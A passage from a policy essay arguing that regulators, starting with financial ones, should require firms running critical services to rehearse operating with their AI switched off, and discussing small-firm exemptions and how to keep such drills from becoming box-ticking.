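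Lawmakers already make some allowance for small firms. DORA exempts firms with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover from yearly testing, and H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses when deciding whom to cover. But size is a poor measure of danger, since a company with eight employees could run the software that dispatches a county's ambulances. A sensible exemption would also depend on who would be hurt if the service failed.

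Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If firms must pass a drill, they have an incentive to choose an easy one, and staff who discover that a fallback doesn't exist will hesitate to report it if the regulator might fine their employer. The regulator could reduce these problems by choosing some of the dates and scenarios itself, and by penalizing firms for failing to repair a weakness but not for finding one. It would then need inspectors who understand the work well enough to recognize an easy scenario. A rigid schedule could also force a hospital to run a live drill when it is short of nurses, so any rule should let staff postpone.

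A limited requirement to rehearse AI shutdown seems worth trying for services whose failure would seriously harm the public. Financial regulators are well placed to start, because they already require tests. They could ask each large firm to use one of those tests to run an important service with all its AI switched off, on a small share of the work and with the same share of the staff. Nobody has yet published a comparison across many organizations of what they lose by working without AI, and the results would provide one.
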